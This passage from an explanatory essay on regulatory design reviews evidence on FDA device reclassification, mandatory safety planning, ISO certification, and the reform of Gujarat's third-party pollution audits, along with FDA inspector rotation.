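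Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of device puts 10 people in hospital each year and another puts 20. If the database records one case in a hundred, it will show about 0.1 and 0.2 a year, so the two types will look alike. If it later records one case in five, it will show 2 and 4, a rise of 1.9 for the safer type and 3.8 for the other. The safer type is probably the one the FDA moved, because the agency chose low-risk devices. Comparing the two rises would then suggest that the move prevented 1.9 hospitalisations a year, even though it had no effect.

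Rogers has some good answers to this, such as estimating proportional instead of absolute changes. In the invented example, the riskier type has twice as many reports both before and after, so a proportional estimate would correctly find no effect. In the real data, a proportional estimate still shows hospitalisations falling by about three-quarters. But there were so few reports before 1996 that the starting proportions are uncertain, and matching devices on such low counts partly matches them on chance variation.

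Rogers also found a fall in serious events reported by people other than manufacturers, whose reports entered the database earlier than manufacturers' did. For 15 device types, Rogers could divide the events by the number of related medical procedures, and the fall was somewhat larger after this adjustment. Rogers could not make the adjustment for another 41 types that moved after 1996. Recalls of the moved devices fell to about half the comparison level, but only from about the seventh year. The recall data begin in 2000, so it is impossible to check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the moves.

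Together, these findings make it fairly unlikely that dropping the Class II check caused much extra harm. They give much weaker support to the claim that dropping it prevented most hospitalisations.

### Lawsuits instead of reviews

Rogers suggests that devices might become safer after a check is removed because their makers become easier to sue. In the early 1990s, a firm sued over a Class II device could often argue that FDA clearance protected it from injury claims under state law, a defence that makers of Class I devices did not have. When a device moved to Class I, its maker therefore escaped the review but faced a greater risk of paying damages. If the review had required little, the firm might do more to make the device safe once it had to worry about lawsuits.

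Rogers tested this explanation by comparing large and small firms. A firm with $5 million in assets that faces a $100 million claim can lose only $5 million before it goes bankrupt, so it has less reason than a large firm to spend money preventing the injury. As the explanation predicts, the chance of at least one safety-related invention rose by more than 150% among the largest firms and by less among smaller ones. Serious adverse events also fell less among the smaller firms. However, all of these firms were publicly traded, so the test provides little evidence about start-ups, and large firms may also have responded more because they care more about their reputations.

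Another test used more than 200 device types that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 2015. The move removed the review without making most firms easier to sue, because most makers of such devices had already lost the legal defence. The Supreme Court had weakened that defence in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996, and a 2008 ruling had restored it mainly for devices with special controls. Rogers found no significant change in hospitalisations, deaths or recalls afterwards.

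| Move | What the maker no longer needed | Exposure to lawsuits | Reported serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II, 12 types | Full approval with clinical evidence | Little changed | Probably rose, but use was not measured |
| Class II to I, 1996 and 1998 | Proof of equivalence | Rose, according to Rogers | Fell, but the database was changing |
| Class II to I, 2015 | Proof of equivalence | Little changed | No clear change |

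This pattern doesn't show whether the 1990s result came from lawsuits or from the changing database. We would expect it if lawsuits had made the difference, but also if the changing database had, because the database was no longer expanding in the same way in 2015.

The timing of the *Lohr* ruling is also a problem for Rogers. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in general in 1996, so both the devices that moved in 1998 and the comparison devices that stayed in Class II had already lost part of it. The moves should therefore have changed firms' legal exposure by less than the explanation requires.

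The 2015 result is more useful evidence about the review itself. Dropping the equivalence check for more than 200 fairly simple device types had no detectable effect on injuries, and recalls did not rise meaningfully over periods of up to eight years. The number of new firms patenting in these types nearly doubled within two years. The check may have prevented a few injuries that the data are too coarse to show, but it probably did little for safety.

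### New devices and old ones

Grennan and Town studied new models of a high-risk implant, and Hwang and colleagues studied novel devices, many of them for the heart. Rogers studied established types that the FDA had judged safe enough for a lighter check. In 1998, a Class II type qualified for this only if it had no reported deaths in the preceding years, people understood what made it work safely, and either users could easily notice a change in the device or changes were unlikely to add risk. A surgeon can't see that a stent's coating will cause trouble in nine months the way a nurse can see that the rail on a hospital bed is loose.

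This suggests that review before sale is most useful when nobody yet knows how a device fails. Once makers and regulators do know, they can write what they have learned into standards, and courts can punish firms that ignore them. FDA records on particular devices fit this account. When the FDA first considered devices that block blood vessels, there was too little clinical information to write performance standards. Decades later there was enough to move the devices to Class II with special controls. For daily-wear contact lenses, the evidence that made strict review unnecessary came largely from the files makers had submitted under it.

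Rogers tested the idea more directly by comparing the age of each device type with the change, after its move, in the share of reported events that were serious. Age was counted from the type's first known clinical study, patent or FDA submission. After moves from Class III to Class II, the share of serious events tended to rise for young types and fall for old ones, and the estimated effect crossed zero at about 30 years. Spinal fusion implants, which date from 1953 by this count, were well past that age when the FDA announced their move in 2007. Devices for blocking blood vessels, which date from 1975, were just short of it in 2002.

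The direction of this result supports the reading, but the threshold is uncertain. It rests on 25 device types, including some moved at firms' request. The effect of age could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of Rogers's figure to nearly twice it. The share of serious events can also mislead, because it falls when a firm starts reporting trivial faults more often, even if no one is safer.

For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was 63 years, twice that for the riskier devices. This is odd, because if age matters by giving people time to learn how devices fail, simple devices should need less time than risky ones. The likely reason is that age made almost no difference for these types. Each extra decade changed the share of serious events by about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 5 for the riskier types. When a line is nearly flat, a tiny error can move the point where it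 crosses zero by decades.

Rogers notes that more than 80% of current Class III types are over 30 years old, but goes too far in calling them a sizable pool of candidates for lighter review. The FDA chose the types it moved to lighter review because their risks looked manageable, and Fiedler points out that those types differ greatly from other Class III devices.

A device could also be on sale for 30 years without anyone knowing much about how it fails, if nobody systematically records which patients received it and how they fared. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from using them, apparently for this reason. They estimated that if evidence collected after sale were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the total benefit from stents could rise by 15% to 18%, because devices could reach patients sooner. They treat this as an extreme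 case, since ordinary use lacks the randomised comparison that makes a trial informative.

The FDA continues to lighten its checks on some devices. RAPS's *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification* describes one recent plan. Whether lawsuits can make up for the missing review depends partly on the country, because American courts award unusually large damages and makers elsewhere may have less to fear. It also depends on the firm, because the small newcomers that respond most to lighter rules are also the most likely to go bankrupt before paying their victims. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to check the devices.

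## Do required procedures and documents change the product?

Besides reviewing devices before sale, the FDA requires most device makers to run a quality management system and keep records showing that they follow it. Food processors and chemical plants have similar duties, as do providers of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act. These management-based requirements rest on the hope that a firm will make a safer product if it has to think about its hazards and write down what it will do about them.

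### When planning is all a regulator can demand

Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring firms to plan makes the most sense when a regulator can't measure the harm each firm causes and firms differ too much or change too quickly for one remedy to suit them all.

Food safety fits this description. American meat inspectors traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but processors sometimes have to ship meat before the results arrive. Processors also vary widely. When the FDA wrote its rule for fruit juice, a fairly narrow industry, it noted that no two processors used the same ingredients, techniques and buildings. Chemical plants pose the same difficulty, and their accidents are so rare that a year without one shows very little about a plant's safety.

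The firm knows its own equipment and staff far better than an inspector does, so the regulator requires it to use that knowledge. Under the food safety system HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a processor draws a flow chart of its production line and identifies what could contaminate the food at each stage. It then picks the points where it can control the danger, such as a cooking step, and chooses its own methods and a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It must also decide how often to check the limit and what to do when a batch misses it, and keep records of all this.

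### Why would a firm carry out its own plan?

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm first decides whether to plan and then, after seeing the plan, whether to carry it out. Suppose the firm thinks planning has a 10% chance of finding a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise will find nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000, so without a legal requirement the firm will plan if planning costs $60,000 but not if it costs $150,000, even if the change would also have benefited the public.

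A law that requires only planning can still lead firms to make changes, because a firm that has already paid for a plan has reason to make any change in it that saves money. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how they use them and look for ways to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify the resulting plan, but the plant doesn't have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That figure could include plants that carried out only a few of their projects, and it relies on the plants' own reports.

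For many hazards, the remedy costs the firm more than it gains, so the regulator has to enforce the plan as well. Enforcement makes planning less attractive to the firm. In the same example, suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected value of planning then drops from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, and a firm that would have studied its hazards voluntarily now prefers not to.

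| Planning pays for the firm | Carrying out the plan pays | What the law must require | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary environmental management |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts toxics law |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with planning records open to the regulator | A firm that looked for savings and found only costs |
| No | No | Both | HACCP |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. In that case, the firm carries out the plan only if the plan's net cost is less than the expected penalty for ignoring it, which is roughly the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In an invented example, a safety measure has a net cost of $2 million and the fine for skipping it is $5 million. If the firm has a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $500,000 and the firm will skip the measure. At a 50% chance,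 the expected penalty is $2.5 million and the firm will pay for the measure.

### How plans turn into paperwork

An inspector can easily see whether a plan exists and whether somebody has signed the daily records. Judging whether the plan covers the right hazards requires understanding the plant about as well as the firm does, and the regulator chose this kind of rule because it lacks that understanding. A firm is therefore likely to be caught if a document is missing, but not if its analysis is bad. A firm that responds sensibly to those odds will complete every document but leave out of its plan any hazard that is expensive to fix and hard for an outsider to spot.

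The first years of HACCP in the United States went roughly as this predicts. The FDA visited fish processors once a year and examined one product line. On about half the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply with it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Officials in two of the department's largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans.

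The Massachusetts law requires only a good-faith and reasonable effort to find alternatives, which an inspector can hardly enforce. Regulators can make the rules more specific. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents, for example, lists eight matters that a plant's written instructions must cover, from initial start-up to equipment inspections. The inspector then has something to check, but the firm also has eight headings to fill in. If the list is long enough, the firm loses the freedom to adapt its plan to its own plant, which was the reason for using this kind of rule.

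Regulators can also require products to meet measured limits. According to the National Academies, regulators tend to combine rules that require management systems with rules aimed at particular sources of risk. The Department of Agriculture added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to HACCP, so that a plant with contaminated meat would fail even if its plan was excellent. But in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department had no authority to impose the *Salmonella* limit, partly because the limit also covered contamination already on the meat when it arrived at the plant.

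A poor safety file can be worse than none, because people who might otherwise have worried about a hazard can believe that somebody has checked it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a file that lists a system's hazards and argues that they are under control. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air pipe near a fuel tank. BAE Systems, the contractor that prepared the file, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had largely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so the analysis became a formality.

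### Planning laws and toxic chemicals

The best evidence that mandatory planning can work comes from American factories. During the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that made plants review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Releases of toxic chemicals fell more at the plants that had to plan, and those plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by changing a process instead of treating the waste afterwards.

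In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report an early version of this result, in which plants under planning laws cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. In the published study, the difference was about 30% and was visible only for about the first six years. This pattern is plausible because a plant finds the easiest reductions when it writes its first plan. After that, it may have little left to find, or it may copy the old plan.

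In *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a review of the book in which Bennear presented some of this work, Speir points out that releases in the states with planning laws were already lower before the laws took effect, and concludes that this undermines any claim that the laws caused the fall. That conclusion goes too far, because difference-in-differences depends on parallel trends, not on equal starting levels. But the lower starting level does suggest that these states differed from the others, perhaps because voters or regulators there were already pressing firms to clean up, and this could have affected the trends too.

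Another weakness is that the data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report their own releases and have to report a chemical only if they use more than a threshold amount. A plant whose use drops from just above the threshold to just below it can stop reporting, so its releases appear to fall to zero. Bennear checked for this by testing whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), she estimated that the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Some of the improvement under planning laws therefore probably reflects changes in reporting, though these are unlikely to explain the rise in source reduction.

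States that passed planning laws often offered advice as well, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003, comparing states with and without pollution prevention programmes. These programmes offered technical help, seminars, grants and awards, and sometimes charged filing fees or penalised plants that failed to report. None legally required a plant to pollute less, but they cut the average plant's releases by 11% to 15%. Plants also learned from others in their industry, including plants in other states. A comparison between states misses the benefit that spreads across state lines, so Bennear's estimate may be too low for this reason, though it may be too high for others.

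Two of Bui and Kapon's findings fit the idea that the chance of getting caught matters. Fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Technical help, which doesn't depend on catching violators, reduced releases only for chemicals not already under conventional regulation, presumably because plants had already dealt with the regulated ones.

The projects a plant carries out after planning also matter. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues examined 334,000 projects to cut pollution at its source, which 21,550 American plants reported between 1991 and 2012. They compared each targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, and separately with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project reduced releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in the year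 the plant carried it out.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of project. Changing raw materials, such as by substituting a different chemical, cut releases a lot. Inventory control, which includes better labels and procedures for using up materials before they expire, had no detectable effect. The plants chose their own projects, so some of the substitutions may have happened anyway. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that a plan reduces pollution mainly when it changes what goes into the process.

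This evidence does not justify replacing pollution limits with required plans. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, by Bennear and Coglianese, reviews several flexible approaches, including mandatory planning, and describes their gains as "marginal and at times only potential". The evidence is thinner on accidents, the kind of harm that planning rules are supposed to suit best. In 2007, Speir found it was still an open question whether the Environmental Protection Agency's accident rule had improved safety at chemical plants. The rule certainly produced paperwork, and a participant at a conference described by Coglianese and Nash put the burden at close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year.

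### Certified management systems

Many firms adopt a management system that no law requires, because customers ask for a certificate. The two best-known standards, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management. An outside auditor checks the firm's system and issues the certificate.

*Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that ISO 14001 requires strict consistency between what a firm says it will do and what it does, and regular monitoring of progress. The standard does not require excellent results, or even full compliance with environmental law, so a firm with modest goals can meet them and keep its certificate. The certificate therefore doesn't mean that the firm's products are good or that its factory is clean.

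Coglianese and Nash describe a survey in which Richard Andrews and colleagues asked about 3,200 American factories how their environmental performance had changed. Factories that had set up a formal environmental system because a customer required it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than factories with no system and no such customer. The two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. Speir objects that the survey measured managers' perceptions, and that managers who have just spent a year installing a system may be inclined to see improvement. Still, the reported gains were in things that a plant's managers and workers control from day to day, whereas large cuts in air and water pollution usually require new equipment, which a procedure does not fund.

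*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian firms, some of which had adopted the ISO 9001 standard. Adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their total injury costs did not differ significantly from those of the other firms. The study matched each adopter with a similar firm, but growing firms have more reason to seek a certificate, so the standard may not have caused all of the extra growth. The study did not measure whether the adopters' products improved.

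An average over all certified firms can be misleading, because some of them follow their procedures and others do not. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed Chinese firms with ISO 9000 certificates (ISO 9001 belongs to the ISO 9000 family). Firms put the standard into daily practice more thoroughly when their customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish neglect. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that implementation also varied among factories with ISO 14001 certificates, and that the factories that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it badly.

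Studies of firms that adopted such a system voluntarily are a weak basis for making it compulsory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the certified firms use their system and cut defects by 20%, while the other half file the documents and change nothing. The average reduction is 10%. A law that forces the remaining firms to adopt the system will mostly reach firms that saw no use for it, so their average reduction is likely to be closer to zero.

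The firm's own attitude may matter more than the system. Robert Kagan and colleagues interviewed managers at 14 pulp mills in several countries and sorted the mills by how committed the managers seemed, before looking at the pollution data. Speir reports that the most committed group discharged a quarter to a third as much water pollution as mills that complied reluctantly. The mills made much the same product, although 14 is a very small sample. But Kagan found that the industry's largest gains over time came when governments tightened their standards.

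### What device makers told the FDA

The FDA's 2011 review, *Understanding Barriers to Medical Device Quality*, drew on interviews with device makers and outside experts, and on the agency's databases of adverse events and recalls. Newberger (2011) summarises it in *FDA Issues Report on Medical Device Quality*, a post on a law firm's blog. Makers told the FDA that they often had to put compliance ahead of quality, because a lapse in compliance was more likely to bring a critical inspection report, a warning letter or another penalty. They also complained that investigators and district offices interpreted the requirements differently.

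The firms had an interest in blaming the inspectors, but their account matches what Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts. An investigator can write up an unsigned form as a clear violation but usually has nothing to cite when a catheter's design seems mediocre. A quality manager with a limited budget will therefore tend to spend it on the forms.

Makers also said that the rules discouraged them from making devices safer. If a firm improved an existing device to remove a risk, the FDA often required it to update or recall the devices already on sale. Under the agency's draft guidance that year, such a change would probably need a new submission and might need a recall. A firm that left the risk alone avoided both. The FDA has good reason to ask about devices that patients are already using, since they have the known fault, but a firm that expects a recall if it fixes a problem may choose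 not to look for problems.

The report's evidence that quality was poor is weaker. The FDA found that reports of serious adverse events had outpaced the industry's growth by 8% a year since 2001. Newberger, whose firm represents device makers, rightly objects that the agency did not adjust for the number of devices in use, and notes that the FDA acknowledged growth in that number might explain part of the rise. Comparing the reports with industry growth corrects for this only partly, because revenue can grow more slowly than the number of devices if prices fall.

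More complete reporting could also explain the rise, since the FDA had been pressing firms to report more and several well-known recalls had made them more careful. The report is useful evidence about what firms thought the rules rewarded, but it does not show that devices were getting worse.

### From compliance to quality

The FDA responded by launching a programme called Case for Quality in 2011. FDA's *Case for Quality* describes compliance as the baseline and encourages makers to go beyond it, for example by catching production errors sooner. The agency also works with an industry partnership, the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, on a voluntary scheme in which outside appraisers assess how well a factory works and the FDA adjusts its oversight of participating factories.

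The FDA says its review showed that makers who managed the common manufacturing risks often became more productive, received fewer complaints, opened fewer internal investigations and spent less on quality problems than their competitors, but it gives no figures. Even with figures, the comparison would be weak evidence that the programme works, because firms that manage risk well are likely to be good at other things too, and a voluntary programme attracts firms that expect to do well in it. A test would need to compare participants with similar firms outside the programme, ideally on how often their devices fail.

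The FDA's guidance on factory software is a more specific attempt to shift effort from documents to testing. It covers the software that makers use to produce devices and run their quality systems, not the software inside the devices. Makers have to show that this software works, and many did so by writing detailed test scripts for every function, following them step by step and saving screenshots. A program that tracks staff training could generate nearly as much paperwork as one that controls sterilisation.

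The FDA issued final guidance on September 24, 2025, and replaced it in February 2026 with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). Under this guidance, a maker first considers what would happen if a software function failed. The risk is high if the failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably endangers patients, as with a program that controls the temperature of a sterilising process. These functions need thorough testing and fuller records. For the training tracker, a tester can explore the program without a script and briefly note what they tested, what they found and whether the result was acceptable. The maker can also rely on logs that the software already keeps.

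The FDA's guidance should help, because testers who don't have to document every click have more time to look for faults. But the maker decides which functions are risky, and it saves money by classing more of them as safe. The guidance replaces many records with fewer judgements that are harder for an inspector to check, as HACCP did for food processors. It is also not binding, and a cautious quality manager may keep saving screenshots in case an investigator still expects them.

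On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its requirements for device makers' quality management systems with ISO 13485, an international standard that many other countries already used. A maker that sells in several countries can now run one system instead of two slightly different ones. The FDA considered the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the change should reduce duplicate paperwork without changing the devices much. The agency does not require an ISO 13485 certificate, and it still inspects makers that have one.

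The switch may make firms' paperwork less frank. Under the old rules, FDA investigators did not routinely read a firm's internal audits, its audits of suppliers or its management reviews, so that firms could be candid in them. Coglianese and Lazer note that American regulators have given companies similar assurances about environmental audits. The new rules dropped the exception for these FDA records. Investigators can now see what a firm knew about its weaknesses and whether it acted on them, which they need to judge more than whether the files are in order. But managers who know that an investigator may read an audit have a reason to write it less candidly.

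## Do audits and inspections find the real faults?

An outside audit, unlike an internal one, shouldn't depend on the firm's candour. But in most outside audit systems the firm chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds a serious fault may lose a customer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

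### The audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required the state's dirtier plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

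But plants hired and paid the auditors. On average, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking them. The Board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the Board gave them only a cursory look. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the Board did not follow up on them, but it lost.

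*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues designed with the Board. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept them. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the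 average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

### What the back-checks found

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gas. Back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some very clean plants, presumably because measuring a low reading properly costs money and writing down a number does not.

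The gap was smaller but still large across all pollutants. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the study's estimates.

| | According to back-checks | According to auditors | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained by better auditors joining the new system.

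About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). For one pollutant, biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen wastewater will take out of a river, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre among plants that did not send their wastewater elsewhere for further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in that pollutant would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the overall reduction as 28%.

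The evidence that plants polluted less is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more truthful. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not significant.

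The reduction came from the dirtiest fifth or so of the readings, and the Board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the Board ordered or threatened closure or disconnection more than 70% of the time. For plants just over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A truthful audit was therefore a much greater threat to a very dirty plant than to a slightly dirty one. If the Board had never punished anybody, honest reports might have changed nothing.

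Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300 per plant. They describe these estimates as far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment, back-checks or the accuracy bonus accounted for most of the effect. Testing them separately would have required many more plants.

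They also argue that some of the parts would fail alone, which seems right. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even if someone occasionally repeats a measurement. And an auditor who is assigned at random but paid only 24,000 rupees still can't afford to take measurements that cost 40,000.

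The bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. At plants under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no such jump at the other plants. But the researchers also showed auditors at that time how they would score accuracy, and some audit firms that had been fully booked in the first year joined the scheme in the second. The bonus probably contributed to the jump but may not explain all of it.

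The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, which suggests they had begun to worry about being caught.

### Did the reform last?

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, the revised scheme assigns auditors at random, pays them a predetermined fee and has academic auditors recheck their work. Since March 2015 a computer system has made the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials choose who audits a plant. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes them as only part of what the experiment tested.

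*Other important issues*, a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, later examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. Air readings in the reports did not match those in the Board's inspection reports or those from chimney monitors. Only 6 of the 26 reports calculated the total amount of pollution a plant emitted, and 5 of those totals were wrong. The Board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors, and the public had no access to the reports.

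This doesn't prove that auditors had gone back to inventing numbers. The chapter doesn't report whether the auditors' readings were too low or too high, and readings taken on different days will differ anyway. The 26 plants also included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile mills. Another round of unannounced back-checks would be a much better test.

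The Board has also had more work and fewer staff. Between 2008 and 2020 the total number of permits it had granted rose by about 250%, from 21,010 to 73,527, but in 2018 the state abolished 223 of its 728 posts. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because they feared the Board, so a weaker Board could reduce the benefit even if the auditors stayed honest.

Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the design. Under an order from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), the board chooses auditors at random, pays them itself, and charges the plants a fixed fee. In return, plants in a middle category of pollution no longer face routine inspections. This saves officials' time but removes a source of independent readings that the board could have compared with the auditors' figures.

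In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change issued the national Environment Audit Rules (2025), which require random assignment and bar auditors from checking businesses in which they have a financial interest. But the rules also list audits that a plant itself commissions among the auditors' tasks, and they leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules therefore don't settle the payment problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed. It also reports that nearly half the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so the boards may lack the staff to act on an honest audit.

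### When the inspector knows the factory

Government inspectors aren't paid by the firm they inspect, but they may still become less effective as they get to know it. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested this with FDA inspections of medical device factories. They matched 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 later recalls and estimated how an inspection's result affected the hazard of a recall.

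Inspection results did predict recalls. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* shows that a plant where the investigator found nothing that needed action had roughly a third less risk of a recall than one where the findings led to official action. This supports inspecting procedures, because the sample findings in the appendix are the kind makers complain about, such as a test method the firm had not properly validated or a failure to open a corrective-action file after the rules for suppliers changed. A missing file may do no harm by itself, but firms that are careless about such things apparently also ship more bad devices.

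Inspection results were reliable only when the investigator had not inspected that plant before, and good results became less reliable the more often the same person had visited. Whatever the inspection result, the risk of a recall was also higher after repeat visits. Compared with the risk after an investigator's first visit to a plant, it was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggests that managers who get to know an investigator may relax their standards.

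The study used recalls because earlier research had counted violations, and a fall in violations could mean either that the plant had improved or that the investigator had become complacent. Ball said in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are harder to manipulate. That is true, but a recall can also happen because somebody did their job. An investigator who knows a plant well might spot a fault that a newcomer would miss and press the firm to recall the device, in which case repeat visits would lead to more recalls and safer devices.

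In the appendix results, after adjusting for other differences, investigators were no more or less likely to recommend official action at plants they had visited before. This makes it a little less likely that familiarity made them lenient or helped them find more, since either would probably have changed how often they recommended action.

### Would rotating inspectors cut recalls by a fifth?

*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports the researchers' estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, at an extra travel cost of $800,000. If this is right, rotation would be very good value.

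But the researchers estimated from past inspections what would happen if someone new made the repeat visits; the FDA did not test rotation. The estimate holds only if the repeat visits caused the extra recalls. The FDA did not assign investigators at random, and repeat visits were more common at plants that already had more recalls, so a troubled plant may attract both return visits and recalls.

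The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for each plant's recent recalls and number of products, the riskiest class of device it made, and the reason for the inspection, and when they compared visits by the same investigator. Still, they could adjust only for what the records contained, and an FDA office may know that a plant is in trouble before that appears in any record.

A rough calculation also suggests that 20% is high. About 67% of the inspections were first visits, 27% were second visits and 6% were third or later visits. If plants were otherwise equally risky and every third or later visit carried the 57% increase, the average risk would be about 9% higher than if all visits had been first visits. Removing that extra risk would cut recalls by about 8%. The 20% figure can be larger because repeat visits were concentrated at plants with many recalls, but at those plants it is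 hardest to tell whether the visits or the plants' own problems caused the recalls.

The 57% figure comes from only 171 third visits, and the risk rose only when the same investigator made consecutive visits. When an investigator returned after a colleague had inspected the plant in between, each such visit was associated with a recall risk about 40% lower. The researchers tested a second policy that fits this finding, under which investigators may return to a plant but never twice in a row. That policy seems the better one to try first, since it keeps some of what an experienced investigator knows. But only 423 inspections were of this kind, and such a large drop may reflect which plants those investigators were sent back to. The FDA could test this by rotating investigators in some randomly chosen districts and not in others.

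### Random visits in California

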